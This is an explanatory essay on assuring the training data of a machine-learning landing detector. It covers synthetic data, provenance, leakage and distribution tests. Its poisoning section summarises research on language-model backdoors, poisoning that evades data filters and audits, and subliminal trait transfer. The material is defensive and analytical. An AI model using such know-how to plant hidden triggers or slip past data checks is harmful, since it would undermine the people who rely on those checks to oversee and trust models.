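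The choice of faults also matters. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) injected sensor faults by hand into simulated missions and describes readings stuck at their lowest or highest value as very common. Its detector achieved a 100% detection rate on the data sets with faulty roll and barometer readings. A value stuck at its limit is easy to notice, so this kind of result is little evidence of how well a detector finds credible errors.

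Banks and Ashmore warn that collecting real fault data may be dangerous. But a human pilot flies the light aircraft that records the landings, so the team can safely cover the recording altimeter's lens or spray it with water if the pilot doesn't use that altimeter.

**Physical simulation** calculates how the aircraft moves and what each sensor would read. It depends on the equations and their parameters being accurate enough for the purpose. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) sorts the differences between simulation and reality into perception, physical dynamics and the complexity of the environment. For the detector, these differences might involve, respectively, laser reflections from wet gravel, compression of the undercarriage, and ruts in the strip.

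**Generative models** learn the statistical pattern of recorded samples and produce new ones with a similar pattern, so the recordings must already contain the variety the team wants. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight simulator instead because generative models need many real images and don't label their output automatically.

**Augmentation** alters recorded samples in ways that shouldn't change the label, such as adding a small random error to the height. It relies on the engineer knowing which changes are harmless. If the real altimeter is accurate to a few inches, random errors of two feet will make a touchdown harder to distinguish from very low flight.

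### Checking synthetic data

Engineers can use statistical tests to compare the distributions of synthetic and recorded readings. This works for ordinary landings, but most faults have few or no recordings to compare against.

Experts can review the samples too. A pilot may notice that the airspeed rises after touchdown, or that a combination of conditions is absurd. Sahu and Carlan describe a coverage tool that might combine sunshine with snow and a rainbow. They filter such combinations by how likely each is in real life, then look for new test data that lower the model's score. The filter has to come first, since impossible or mislabelled samples would lower the score too. Experts can still overlook regularities that a network will learn, such as noise that repeats exactly every hundred readings.

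A more direct check is to train a network on synthetic samples and test it on real ones. If this network performs nearly as well as one trained on real samples, the synthetic data contain most of what the task needs, at least for the conditions in the test. The check requires some real examples of each rare condition. EASA similarly wants test data ideally from real operation, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits within which the aircraft is designed to fly.

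The reverse check, training on real samples and testing on synthetic ones, is harder to interpret. A generator that made a thousand near-copies of one perfect landing would score highly. A low score may mean the synthetic samples are unrealistic or wrongly labelled, but it may also mean they contain conditions missing from the recordings, which is why they were made.

### Runways at night

Chigot and colleagues trained networks on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. Their real training set had 1,000 daytime images from 19 airports. Their synthetic set had 5,000 daytime and 5,000 night images from 199 airports, made with the flight simulator X-Plane 12. They tested the networks on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight other airports. The scores are average precision, out of 100:

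| Training images | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Both, with an extra loss term that aligns real and synthetic features | 67.50 | 43.75 |

On daytime images, the network trained only on synthetic images scored about one point lower than the one trained on real images. This small gap may overstate the simulator's realism, because the synthetic set had ten times as many images and airports. Adding real images to the synthetic set raised the daytime score by more than nine points, so the synthetic images lacked something useful.

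The synthetic images nearly tripled the score on real night photographs. Chigot and colleagues don't report how a network trained on synthetic daytime images did at night, so part of the gain may come from the variety of airports rather than the darkness. They also had no network trained on real night images, so it is unknown how much of the remaining 14-point drop from day to night comes from the simulator and how much from the difficulty of seeing runways in the dark.

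Bougacha and colleagues measured the gap between simulators using images from five sources, including X-Plane. A network trained only on X-Plane images did well on those but poorly on images from the other four sources. The network trained on all five had the best average score. A team that can't get real images of a condition can at least reserve one simulator's images for testing, though two simulators may share the same error.

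Simulated faults can also turn out to be false. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports a search for faults in the control software of small drones. Field tests reproduced four of the six faults found in simulation. The other two arose because the simulation differed from the real drones in geofencing (keeping a drone inside a set area) and failsafe behaviour. Six cases are too few to reliably estimate how often simulated faults are false, and field-testing these six couldn't reveal faults that the simulator had missed.

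### Can synthetic data add knowledge?

The main objection to synthetic data is that they are circular, because the generator learned from the same few recordings that the team wants to supplement. Let $W$ be the facts about real landings, $D$ the recordings and $S$ the synthetic samples. If the generator's only source is the recordings, then

$$I(W;S)\le I(W;D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The synthetic samples can't tell a network more about real landings than the recordings could.

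If a team has recorded five independent gusty landings, the next one has a 2 in 6 chance of a jolt outside their range. A synthetic data generator that stays within that range will miss a third of such landings on average, however many samples it produces. It can also produce data that varies less than reality. A bell curve fitted to five values by maximum likelihood, a standard method, has on average only 80% of the true variance. Training data drawn from that curve would contain too few very hard and very soft touchdowns, which is one way a generator can amplify bias.

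The objection is correct for a generator that has no other source of knowledge. But a simulator also contains physics that nobody learned from the recordings. If the undercarriage behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$ under an aircraft of mass $m$, and the wings still carry the weight at touchdown, an aircraft descending at speed $v$ experiences a peak acceleration of

$$a_{\max}=v\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

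For a light aircraft with a mass of 1,000 kg and a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a descent at 1 metre per second gives a jolt of 10 metres per second squared, or about 1 g. If $k/m$ is four times as large for the unmanned aircraft, its jolt at the same descent speed will be about 2 g. A generator fitted to the light aircraft's landings could not have produced this figure. The night images support the same reply, because the simulator contained information about runway lighting that the daytime photographs lacked.

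This reply holds only for effects that the simulator models. If its altimeter model returns the true height plus a little noise, simulated rain will never produce the false reflections of a wet landing. The parameters must also come from a source other than the light aircraft's recordings. If the engineers adjust $k$ until the simulated jolts match those recordings, they have simulated the light aircraft again. They could instead drop the unmanned aircraft from a small height and measure how its undercarriage responds. Soft earth also gives way, so they would need to measure that too.

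Some faults will be missing from both the recordings and the simulator. Zeller and colleagues propose running a new system in shadow mode before it controls a train, so that it receives real inputs but its outputs have no effect, and collecting data on failure conditions. The landing detector could also run in shadow mode, on an unmanned aircraft that detects landing by other means. The team could then label each real sensor failure from the video and compare it with the simulated ones.

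## Deliberate corruption and the record of origin

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model learns. Banks and Ashmore treat it as a matter of semantic correctness (D4) and assume that the attacker can alter a small fraction of the data. Poisoning differs from accidental error because an attacker can find out what the checks are and choose samples that pass them.

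If someone altered 50 of the 100,000 labels in the landing data, an audit of 1,497 random labels would have a 47% chance of missing all 50. An audit of that size is enough to support a limit of one wrong label in 500, and the data set would meet that limit, since only one label in 2,000 would be wrong. Such a limit makes sense for scattered mistakes, but an attacker can concentrate 50 wrong labels where they do the most harm.

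Some attackers want to raise a model's overall error, while others plant a backdoor that makes it fail only on particular inputs. A landing detector that reports "Landed" while still in the air for one rare combination of readings could score almost perfectly in ordinary tests.

### Outlier filters and a certified bound

Banks and Ashmore suggest that tools for detecting poisoning could strengthen a safety argument, and they cite one work on the subject, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017). That paper analyses filters that delete outliers before training. One filter deletes any sample too far from the average of its class. Another measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages.

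They assume a strong attacker, who knows the filter and all $n$ clean samples and adds $\varepsilon n$ samples of their own. For any choice of weights $\theta$, they calculate

$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of samples that the filter lets through. The sum is the average loss on the clean samples. The other term is the loss if every added sample sits at the worst point that the filter allows.

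Training minimizes the total loss on the clean and added samples. Whatever the attacker adds, this minimum is at most $U(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean samples alone is also at most $U(\theta)$. If some $\theta$ has an average clean loss of 0.05 and no permitted sample gives it a loss above 0.4, then an attacker who adds ten samples per hundred clean ones can raise the average clean loss to at most 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.09.

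The bound on the finished model's test loss is approximate, because it assumes that training and test losses on clean data are close and that the filter deletes little useful clean data. It also assumes that training finds the true minimum. That is realistic for the simple linear classifiers in the experiments but not for neural networks, and Steinhardt and colleagues say that their bounds do not hold for neural network losses. The method therefore cannot certify the landing detector. The bound also concerns average loss, so it would provide little information about a rare, targeted failure.

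The experiments are still informative about filters:

| Task | Averages used by the filter | Samples added per 100 clean | Test error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | True | 30 | At most 4% |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | Calculated from the poisoned data | 30 | 40% |
| Photograph of a dog or a fish | True | 30 | At most 4% |
| Photograph of a dog or a fish | Calculated from the poisoned data | 30 | 22% |
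| Favourable or unfavourable review | True | 3 | 23% |

Without poisoning, the error was about 1% on both image tasks and 12% on the reviews. The image tasks were safe only when the filter used the true averages, which no real defender knows. When the filter calculated the averages from the data, the added samples shifted them and therefore the filter. The reviews were vulnerable even with the true averages, because they have tens of thousands of features, many of them irrelevant, which left the attacker plenty of room within the region the filter accepted.

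Steinhardt and colleagues recommend their bound for comparing defences at the design stage, partly because calculating it requires clean data. Banks and Ashmore's phrase "detection tools" therefore overstates what the method can do.

A team could build the filter from a small set of trusted data, but an attacker who corrupts that set also corrupts the filter. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses filters built this way and proves that, depending on the data and the threshold, an attacker either can never reach the model they want or can get as close to it as they like. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with enough of it could train on it alone.

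More recent filters have also failed against some attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences applied to training data. The poisoned answers looked ordinary but made language models trained on them favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. No defence reliably stopped the effect, even when a judging model received a full description of the attack or another model rewrote every answer.

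In the main experiments, however, every sample came from the attacker's model, so a filter that deleted a tenth of the data set would leave nine-tenths of the attacker's samples in place. The results are therefore most relevant to a team that accepts a whole data set from one supplier. Draganov and colleagues recommend supplementing filters with records of origin, checks on whole distributions and audits of the trained model.

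### Influence analysis and inspection of the model

Influence analysis starts from a suspicious output and estimates which training samples contributed to it. Koh and Liang adapted the technique from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. If $z$ is a test sample and $z_i$ a training sample, removing $z_i$ changes the loss on $z$ by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i)$$

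The gradients $\nabla\ell$ measure how each sample's loss responds to small changes in the weights, and $H$ measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights. A large positive value means that removing $z_i$ would increase the model's loss on $z$. If $z$ is a flight sample with the false label Landed, the samples with large positive values are those that led the network to predict Landed for $z$.

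The estimate is less reliable for large neural networks, whose loss has a complicated shape. It can also miss an attack spread over many samples, each with a small effect. The landing detector is small enough that the team can test a batch more directly, by leaving it out, retraining with several random seeds, and checking whether the suspicious output disappears. But the team needs a suspicious output first, and a backdoor may not produce one before the aircraft is in service.

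Ordinary tests of a trained model are unlikely to reveal that its training data was deliberately corrupted. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor from pretraining data survived later training on clean data while general ability stayed the same. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Audits designed to look for hidden preferences do somewhat better. When Draganov and colleagues had programs question the trained models, these audits sometimes detected the attack, but they did worse when the preference appeared only after a password.

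A network with four inputs allows a much more thorough inspection. If each reading can take 100 values, a computer can run the network on all 100 million combinations and list every region in which it outputs Landed. An engineer can then look for regions that make no physical sense, such as one at high airspeed and 300 feet. The search is complete only if the aircraft rounds its readings to the same 100 values before the network receives them. The search becomes impossible if the team adds the previous five seconds of readings to the input, since ten readings a second from four channels make 200 inputs.

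### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data that the attacker controls. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this percentage matters. The team trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and gave most of the larger ones proportionally more clean text. The poisoned samples were meant to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

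The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller data set, the number of altered samples also mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference.

The figure of 250 comes from testing one harmless, easily learned behaviour in language models, so it should not be applied to a small network that reads an altimeter. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive safety training, though in a related experiment further training on clean text weakened it.

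Follow-up results conflict on whether poisoning persists more in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that more of their backdoor survived in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), later training left about 40% of the poison's effect in a model with 65 million parameters but less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion. That experiment measured a shift in which of two answers a model preferred, so the results may differ because a hidden response to a trigger is more durable than a general preference.

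The effect of poisoning sometimes depends on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned samples. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000 (both 40%). *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured general loss of quality instead of a backdoor, and found that this loss grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. Adding clean data therefore dilutes this kind of damage.

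*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to reply in German to a person with a certain name. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. The minimum seemed to depend on the batch size, the number of examples that training processes at once. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect persisted as the experimenters added clean examples, up to 400,000.

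A percentage limit can therefore seem safer than it is. If a data requirement allows 0.1% of documents to be unfit, a set of 10 million documents may contain 10,000 unfit ones, which is 40 times the 250 that were enough for Souly and colleagues. Lowering the percentage reduces that number, but it rises again as the data set grows.

A related problem with random audits is that the sample needed to find one of a fixed number of altered documents grows with the data set, whereas the sample needed to estimate an error rate stays roughly the same. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of 250 altered documents, auditors must read about 1.2% of the set, which is 12,000 documents out of a million or 1.2 million out of 100 million. They must also recognise the altered document when they see it.

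### Traits in data that look unrelated

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they named subliminal learning, in which reviewers would have nothing to recognise in the training data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The experimenters train another model, the student, on the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says the cat.

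Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from unrelated models. They offered a mathematical explanation: under certain conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights and learns to imitate the teacher's outputs becomes more like the teacher in general, and so acquires traits that the outputs do not mention.

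Nief and colleagues later found that the effect also depended on the instruction at the start of each conversation. When that instruction was the same in training and testing, one model mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers, depending on the instruction's wording, compared with 9% before training. When the instruction differed, the figure was at most 20%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on, a common shortcut known as LoRA, and they concluded that the add-on causes the effect.

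In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect without the add-on, so the add-on cannot be the only cause. They also transferred preferences between models with different starting weights, training texts and designs, though much more weakly. When teacher and student were copies of one small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among these students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. The traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in small models, so the results do not prove that dangerous traits transfer as easily.

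How often each number occurs may partly explain the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in one family of models and 5–36% in another. Earlier work on larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, which suggests that order matters more in those models.

No individual sample in such lists is wrong, so a reviewer who reads the lists one at a time will find no error. Comparing how often each item appears with the output of an untreated copy of the teacher might reveal a signal, but would miss one in the order of the items. The team can more easily ask which model produced the data, what instructions it had and what data it had learned from. Subliminal learning is probably a minor risk for the landing detector, which starts from random weights and gets its synthetic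 samples from a different kind of program. The risk is much greater for a system that fine-tunes one language model on the output of another.

### Hashes, signatures and custody

A provenance record lets a team answer such questions without inspecting the content. It relies on the cryptographic hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit number, and changing one label in the file produces a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

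An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace its stored hash. The person responsible for the data therefore signs the hash with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one.

Version control records each version of the data set, who changed it, when and why. A chain of custody lists who held the data at each step, from the recorder on the aircraft to the computer that trains the network. Both protect the data only after their first entry, so the team should hash each recording as soon as the flight ends, before anyone copies or converts it.

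Banks and Ashmore expect data from real systems to be correct in form and meaning if a structured process records them under strong configuration control. This is too optimistic, because version control preserves a recorded height even if it is wrong. They refer to the *Data Safety Guidance*, which a British working group published in 2018, for help against poisoning. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published similar guidance on AI data security, which recommends tracking where data came from, verifying their integrity with hashes, and digitally signing trusted revisions.

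Documentation for people who did not collect the data is usually a datasheet, a set of written answers to standard questions. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) describes the original template as covering why the data set exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and processed it, how they distribute and maintain it, and legal and ethical matters. Croissant is a machine-readable format for such information. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference required it for data sets submitted to its 2025 track on data sets and benchmarks.

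Winata and colleagues object that both describe a data set without measuring its quality. They add that people who use data sets seldom consult datasheets, largely because the answers are open-ended. Their alternative, DataRubrics, scores ten aspects of a data set, including its sources, annotators and quality checks. But people or language models assign the scores by reading the paper that describes the data set, so a false statement in the paper could still earn a good score. For safety evidence, each entry in a datasheet should point to something a reviewer can check, such as a signed calibration certificate for the altimeter.

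### A record for the landing data

Suppose the landing team keeps signed hashes of every recording and label file, a flight log, and the version of the generative tool that produced each synthetic batch.

| Event | Does the record reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes labels after the labeller has signed the file | Yes, because the hash no longer matches |
| Someone adds 40 landings that no aircraft flew | Yes, if a reviewer compares the recordings with the flight log |
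| The team downloads an altered copy of the generative tool | Yes, if the supplier publishes a signed hash of the real one |
| An authorised labeller deliberately marks flight samples as Landed | No, because the signature is genuine |
| The supplier builds a fault into the generative tool | No, because the signed tool is the faulty one |
| Dirt on the altimeter's lens distorts the heights | No, because the file contains exactly what the altimeter measured |

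To detect the last three events, the team has to compare the data with independent evidence, such as the video, a second altimeter or synthetic landings from another tool.

The record is also useful after someone finds a fault. If a reviewer discovers one deliberately wrong label, they can use the record to identify the labeller and find everything else that person labelled. Accident investigators can use it to identify the exact files used to train the network that flew, which provides the forensic auditability that Banks and Ashmore ask for.

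The team should then remove everything from the corrupt source, even samples that look normal. In *Homeopathic Learning*, the unwanted behaviour became more common and then less common as the poisoned share of a fixed-size training set grew. Removing only some of the poisoned samples from a heavily poisoned set could therefore make the behaviour more common. The team should also retrain the network from new random weights, because continuing to train the old one on clean data may leave a backdoor in place.

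## Comparing one data set with another

A record of origin also identifies which samples come from the same landing. The team needs this to keep training and verification data apart, because a detector can pass verification by memorising landings from its training data. This is a form of leakage, in which information from test data enters training. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists eight types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan identified. They include duplicates, preprocessing fitted to training and test data together, and test samples that are not independent of the training samples.

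### Exact and near duplicates

A program can find exact copies by comparing cryptographic hashes, and near duplicates by comparing perceptual hashes. As OpenTeams explains, to compute a perceptual hash the program shrinks an image, removes the colour, splits the result into coarse and fine patterns, and records whether each pattern is stronger or weaker than average. Similar images have hashes that differ in only a few bits.

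*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of images of data-centre hardware, treats images as near duplicates if at most 6 of 64 bits differ, and keeps each group of near duplicates within one part of the data. With a random split, 75% of the test images would have had a near duplicate in the training data.

The grouping rule matters as much as the limit. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), which uses product photographs collected from the web, links images in chains, so a series of similar images can place two very different ones in the same group. Raising the limit from two bits to six increased the largest group from 131 images to 617. *E-Waste-Bench* avoids such chains by comparing every image with the one at the centre of its group.

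Perceptual hashes often miss cropped, rotated and mirrored copies. To find these, engineers can search a network's feature space for training and test images that lie unusually close together, then inspect the closest pairs by eye.

Duplicates can inflate a classifier's test accuracy a lot or very little. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, audited 128 public data sets of time series and other ordered measurements. In one set of satellite data on crops, 16% of the test samples had an exact copy in the training data. A classifier got 99.2% of these right but only 72.2% of the others, so the copies raised its overall accuracy to 76.6%. In a set on household power use, 37% of the test samples were copies, but accuracy on the rest was 99.1%.

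Hashes are of little use for the landing detector. Two readings taken a tenth of a second apart will probably differ slightly, so their hashes won't match, and readings from two unrelated landings may be identical once the aircraft has stopped. The flight log is better evidence of which samples are related.

### Samples from the same landing

Suppose the team has 100 landings, each with 3,000 samples recorded over five minutes, and randomly assigns 80% of the samples to the training data and 20% to the verification data. Then 96% of the verification samples were recorded a tenth of a second before or after a training sample.

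A program could exploit this without learning anything about landing, by finding the training sample recorded closest in time to each verification sample and copying its label. Since the label changes only three times in a landing, the program would be right about 99.9% of the time, but it would be useless on a new landing. The detector doesn't receive the time, but height and airspeed can identify the moment within a landing almost as well. If false reflections made the altimeter read 60 feet after one wet touchdown, the network could memorise that combination of readings and then classify the other samples from the same landing correctly. It could still fail on the next wet landing, where the false reading might be 40 feet.

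Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how far this kind of split inflates results. They trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from single slices of brain scans. In one experiment they split the slices at random, and in another they kept all of a person's slices together. These are the test accuracies for one of their three networks:

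| Data | People | Slices split at random | People kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (OASIS) | 200 | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| The same scans with random labels | 200 | 93.7% | 50.8% |
| Parkinson's (PPMI) | 200 | 96.1% | 48.1% |
| Parkinson's (Versilia) | 34 | 92.6% | 51.4% |

The result with random labels is the most convincing evidence. Each person received one label by chance, so there was no disease pattern to learn, and the network must have scored 93.7% by recognising people. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted badly, so better training might have narrowed the gap on the real labels.

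Every slice from one person has the same label, whereas a landing contains all four labels. Recordings of epileptic seizures are more like landings, because they also contain normal periods and so have more than one label. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find seizures in such recordings of brain activity. Its accuracy was 79.1% with a random split and 65.1% on new people. For diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, where each person had only one label, accuracy fell from 99.8% with a random split to 53.0% on new people. Only 17 of the 63 published studies they reviewed had clearly avoided this leakage.

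Some industrial work still takes training and test data from the same recordings. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a system that uses pressure readings to distinguish no leak, one leak and two leaks. The data contained one 30-second recording of each leak state at each of 15 combinations of gas and liquid flow. Accuracy was 93.3% when training and test data came from the same recordings. It was 59.1% when the test data came from flow combinations left out of training, and the system then raised a false alarm on 34.1% of the leak-free samples.

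Two causes could have contributed to this drop. A model may have recognised the individual recordings, or it may have learned to detect leaks but only at familiar flows. A second recording of each combination would have separated the two. Either way, the 93.3% does not support using the system at a new flow.

### Choosing what to hold out

The right split depends on the claim in the safety case:

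| Claim about the detector | Keep together in one part of the data |
|---|---|
| It works on future landings at the same strips | All samples from one landing, and preferably from one day |
| It works at strips it has never seen | All landings at one strip |
| It works on other aircraft of the same type | All landings by one aircraft |

Whether a split between training and test data is sound depends on the claim it is meant to support. The nuScenes driving data set keeps each drive in one part of the split. This is reasonable for detecting other cars, because they move, but different drives revisit the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that about 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples were recorded within 5 metres of a training sample. Systems that draw a map of the road could therefore score well by memorizing locations. On splits that separated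 locations, some of these systems lost more than 45 points of mean average precision.

Holding out larger groups leaves fewer independent cases. If the team has landings from six strips and holds out two, it has two examples of a new strip, however many landings were recorded on each. The team can rotate the strips so that each is held out once, but six examples still support only a weak claim about strips in general.

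The team should split the data before any other processing. If it fits the generative tool to all the landings, synthetic training samples may be near-copies of verification landings. If it scales the readings using the mean of the whole data set, some information about the verification data reaches the network.

*Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sensible order for preparing vehicle sensor data, which is to divide the recordings before cutting them into short windows, and to calculate the scaling from the training data alone. The method also discards readings around each change between healthy and faulty operation. The landing team shouldn't copy that step for verification, because it would remove the seconds around touchdown, when the detector is most likely to be wrong.

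### When training data are verifiable

Under area D9, data should be verifiable, but Banks and Ashmore accept that direct verification may be impossible. If a tester runs the network on a training sample and gets the recorded label, this shows only that the network fits that sample.

A practical version of D9 is that, for each data requirement, the team can hold back samples it can show are independent of the training data. For example, if the team has recorded only five landings in severe gusts and trains on all five, it has none left to verify the requirement covering such landings.

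The word "demonstrably" matters because many data sets lack the necessary records. Swelam and colleagues found that 41 of their 128 data sets had test data that were not independent of the training data. They couldn't tell for another 65 because information was missing, such as which person or machine produced each sample. Recording the flight, strip and aircraft takes seconds during collection but may be impossible years later.

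### Tests for a difference in distribution

Training and verification data should come from different landings, but the recorded landings should still resemble those of the unmanned aircraft. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two data sets on one variable. For every value $x$, it takes the share of samples at or below $x$ in each set, and finds the largest gap between these shares:

$$D=\max_x\,|F_A(x)-F_B(x)|$$

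If both sets contain $n$ independent samples from the same distribution, and $n$ is fairly large, chance makes $D$ exceed the following limit in about 5% of comparisons:

$$D_{\text{crit}}\approx 1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The limit is about 0.19 for 100 samples in each data set and 0.019 for 10,000. Suppose the peak jolt at touchdown is below 1 g in 50% of one aircraft's landings and 55% of the other's, and this is the largest gap between the two distributions. The same difference of 0.05 passes the test with 100 landings from each aircraft and fails it with 10,000.

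Passing the test with 10,000 landings doesn't establish safety either. If 1% of the unmanned aircraft's touchdowns are so gentle that the detector misses them, those touchdowns can change the true value of $D$ by at most 0.01, so the test will usually pass. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* recommends the Anderson–Darling test for such differences because it gives more weight to extreme values. But that test may also detect differences in extreme values that don't affect the model.

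Statistical significance is therefore not a safety threshold. What matters for safety is whether the difference is small enough to be harmless. The team could find a limit by adding small offsets to the recorded jolts and measuring when the detector's errors become unacceptable. Suppose this gives a limit of 0.1 g for the difference in average peak jolt, and jolts have a standard deviation of 0.2 g on both aircraft:

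| Landings per aircraft | Observed difference | 95% confidence interval | Statistically significant? | Shown to be within 0.1 g? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 g | −0.03 to 0.13 g | No | No |
| 5,000 | 0.05 g | 0.042 to 0.058 g | Yes | Yes |

The team should require the whole interval to lie within the limit. More landings then make it easier to show that a difference is harmless, whereas they make the significance test easier to fail.

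One of DataEval's tests treats any batch of more than 75 samples as if it had 75. This stops the test from flagging trivial differences, but the test then applies the same tolerance to every quantity, whether or not a difference in that quantity would be dangerous.

All these calculations also assume independent samples, so the team should compare one value per landing, such as the peak jolt.

### Comparing several variables together

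Two data sets can match on each variable separately and still differ. Suppose each landing's airspeed is either low (scaled to 0) or high (scaled to 1), and so is its descent rate. In set A, half the landings are slow and gentle (0, 0) and half are fast and steep (1, 1). In set B, half are slow and steep (0, 1) and half are fast and gentle (1, 0). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov difference between the sets is 0 for both variables.

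Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect the difference because it compares whole samples. A function $k$ measures the similarity of two samples, for example $k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2}$, which is 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within each set minus twice the average similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(a,a')}+\overline{k(b,b')}-2\,\overline{k(a,b)}$$

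Within each set, two randomly drawn landings are identical half the time and otherwise have a similarity of $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, so the average is 0.568. Every landing in A has a similarity of $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, to every landing in B. The discrepancy is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 0.736 = 0.40, whereas identical distributions would give 0. To judge whether chance could explain it, engineers pool the landings, repeatedly split them at random into two sets, and count how often the discrepancy is at least as large. The answer depends on how quickly they choose to make $k$ fall with distance.

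Engineers can instead train a classifier to predict which data set each sample came from. An AUC well above 0.5 means the sets differ. This test can also show which readings distinguish them. But a perfect score may come from a harmless difference, such as one altimeter recording an extra decimal place.

The classifier test is vulnerable to leakage. DataEval's version divides samples into folds so that it never scores a sample it has trained on. If an engineer enters individual readings, one landing's readings will end up in several folds. The classifier can then match a reading to others from the same landing that it trained on and assign it to their data set, which produces a high AUC even if the two aircraft behave identically. The engineer can prevent this by keeping each landing's readings in one fold or by entering one row per landing.

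### From the light aircraft to the unmanned one

Area D8 asks for data compatible with the target computer. In practice, a training sample should contain the numbers that this computer would have received at that moment. Here are some imagined differences between the two aircraft:

| Recorder on the light aircraft | Computer on the unmanned aircraft | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the highest acceleration in each tenth of a second | Keeps only the latest reading | A jolt lasting 0.05 seconds goes unrecorded in half of touchdowns |
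| Receives height immediately | Receives height 0.2 seconds late | In a descent of 5 feet per second, the height reads 1 foot too high |
| Stores height to the nearest inch | Stores heights of 0 to 500 feet in 256 steps | The height changes in jumps of about 2 feet |

A schema check would accept both versions of every reading, so the team should apply the target computer's filtering, delay and rounding to the recordings and train on the result. It should also run the finished network on both the development computer and the target with identical inputs, because differences in arithmetic may change the answer when two labels have almost the same probability.

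The team could isolate the effect of the sensors by mounting the unmanned aircraft's instruments on the light aircraft beside the original ones. Both sets of instruments would record the same landings, so any difference between the recordings would come from the instruments and their position.

In a similar arrangement, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained networks to locate a person in a mine from a phone's magnetic readings, and carried three phones in one bracket. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random split overstated performance by 0.14 compared with a test on a new phone, and by 0.41 compared with a test on a new person. If the same pattern holds for landings, replacing the human pilot with an autopilot may matter more than replacing the altimeter.

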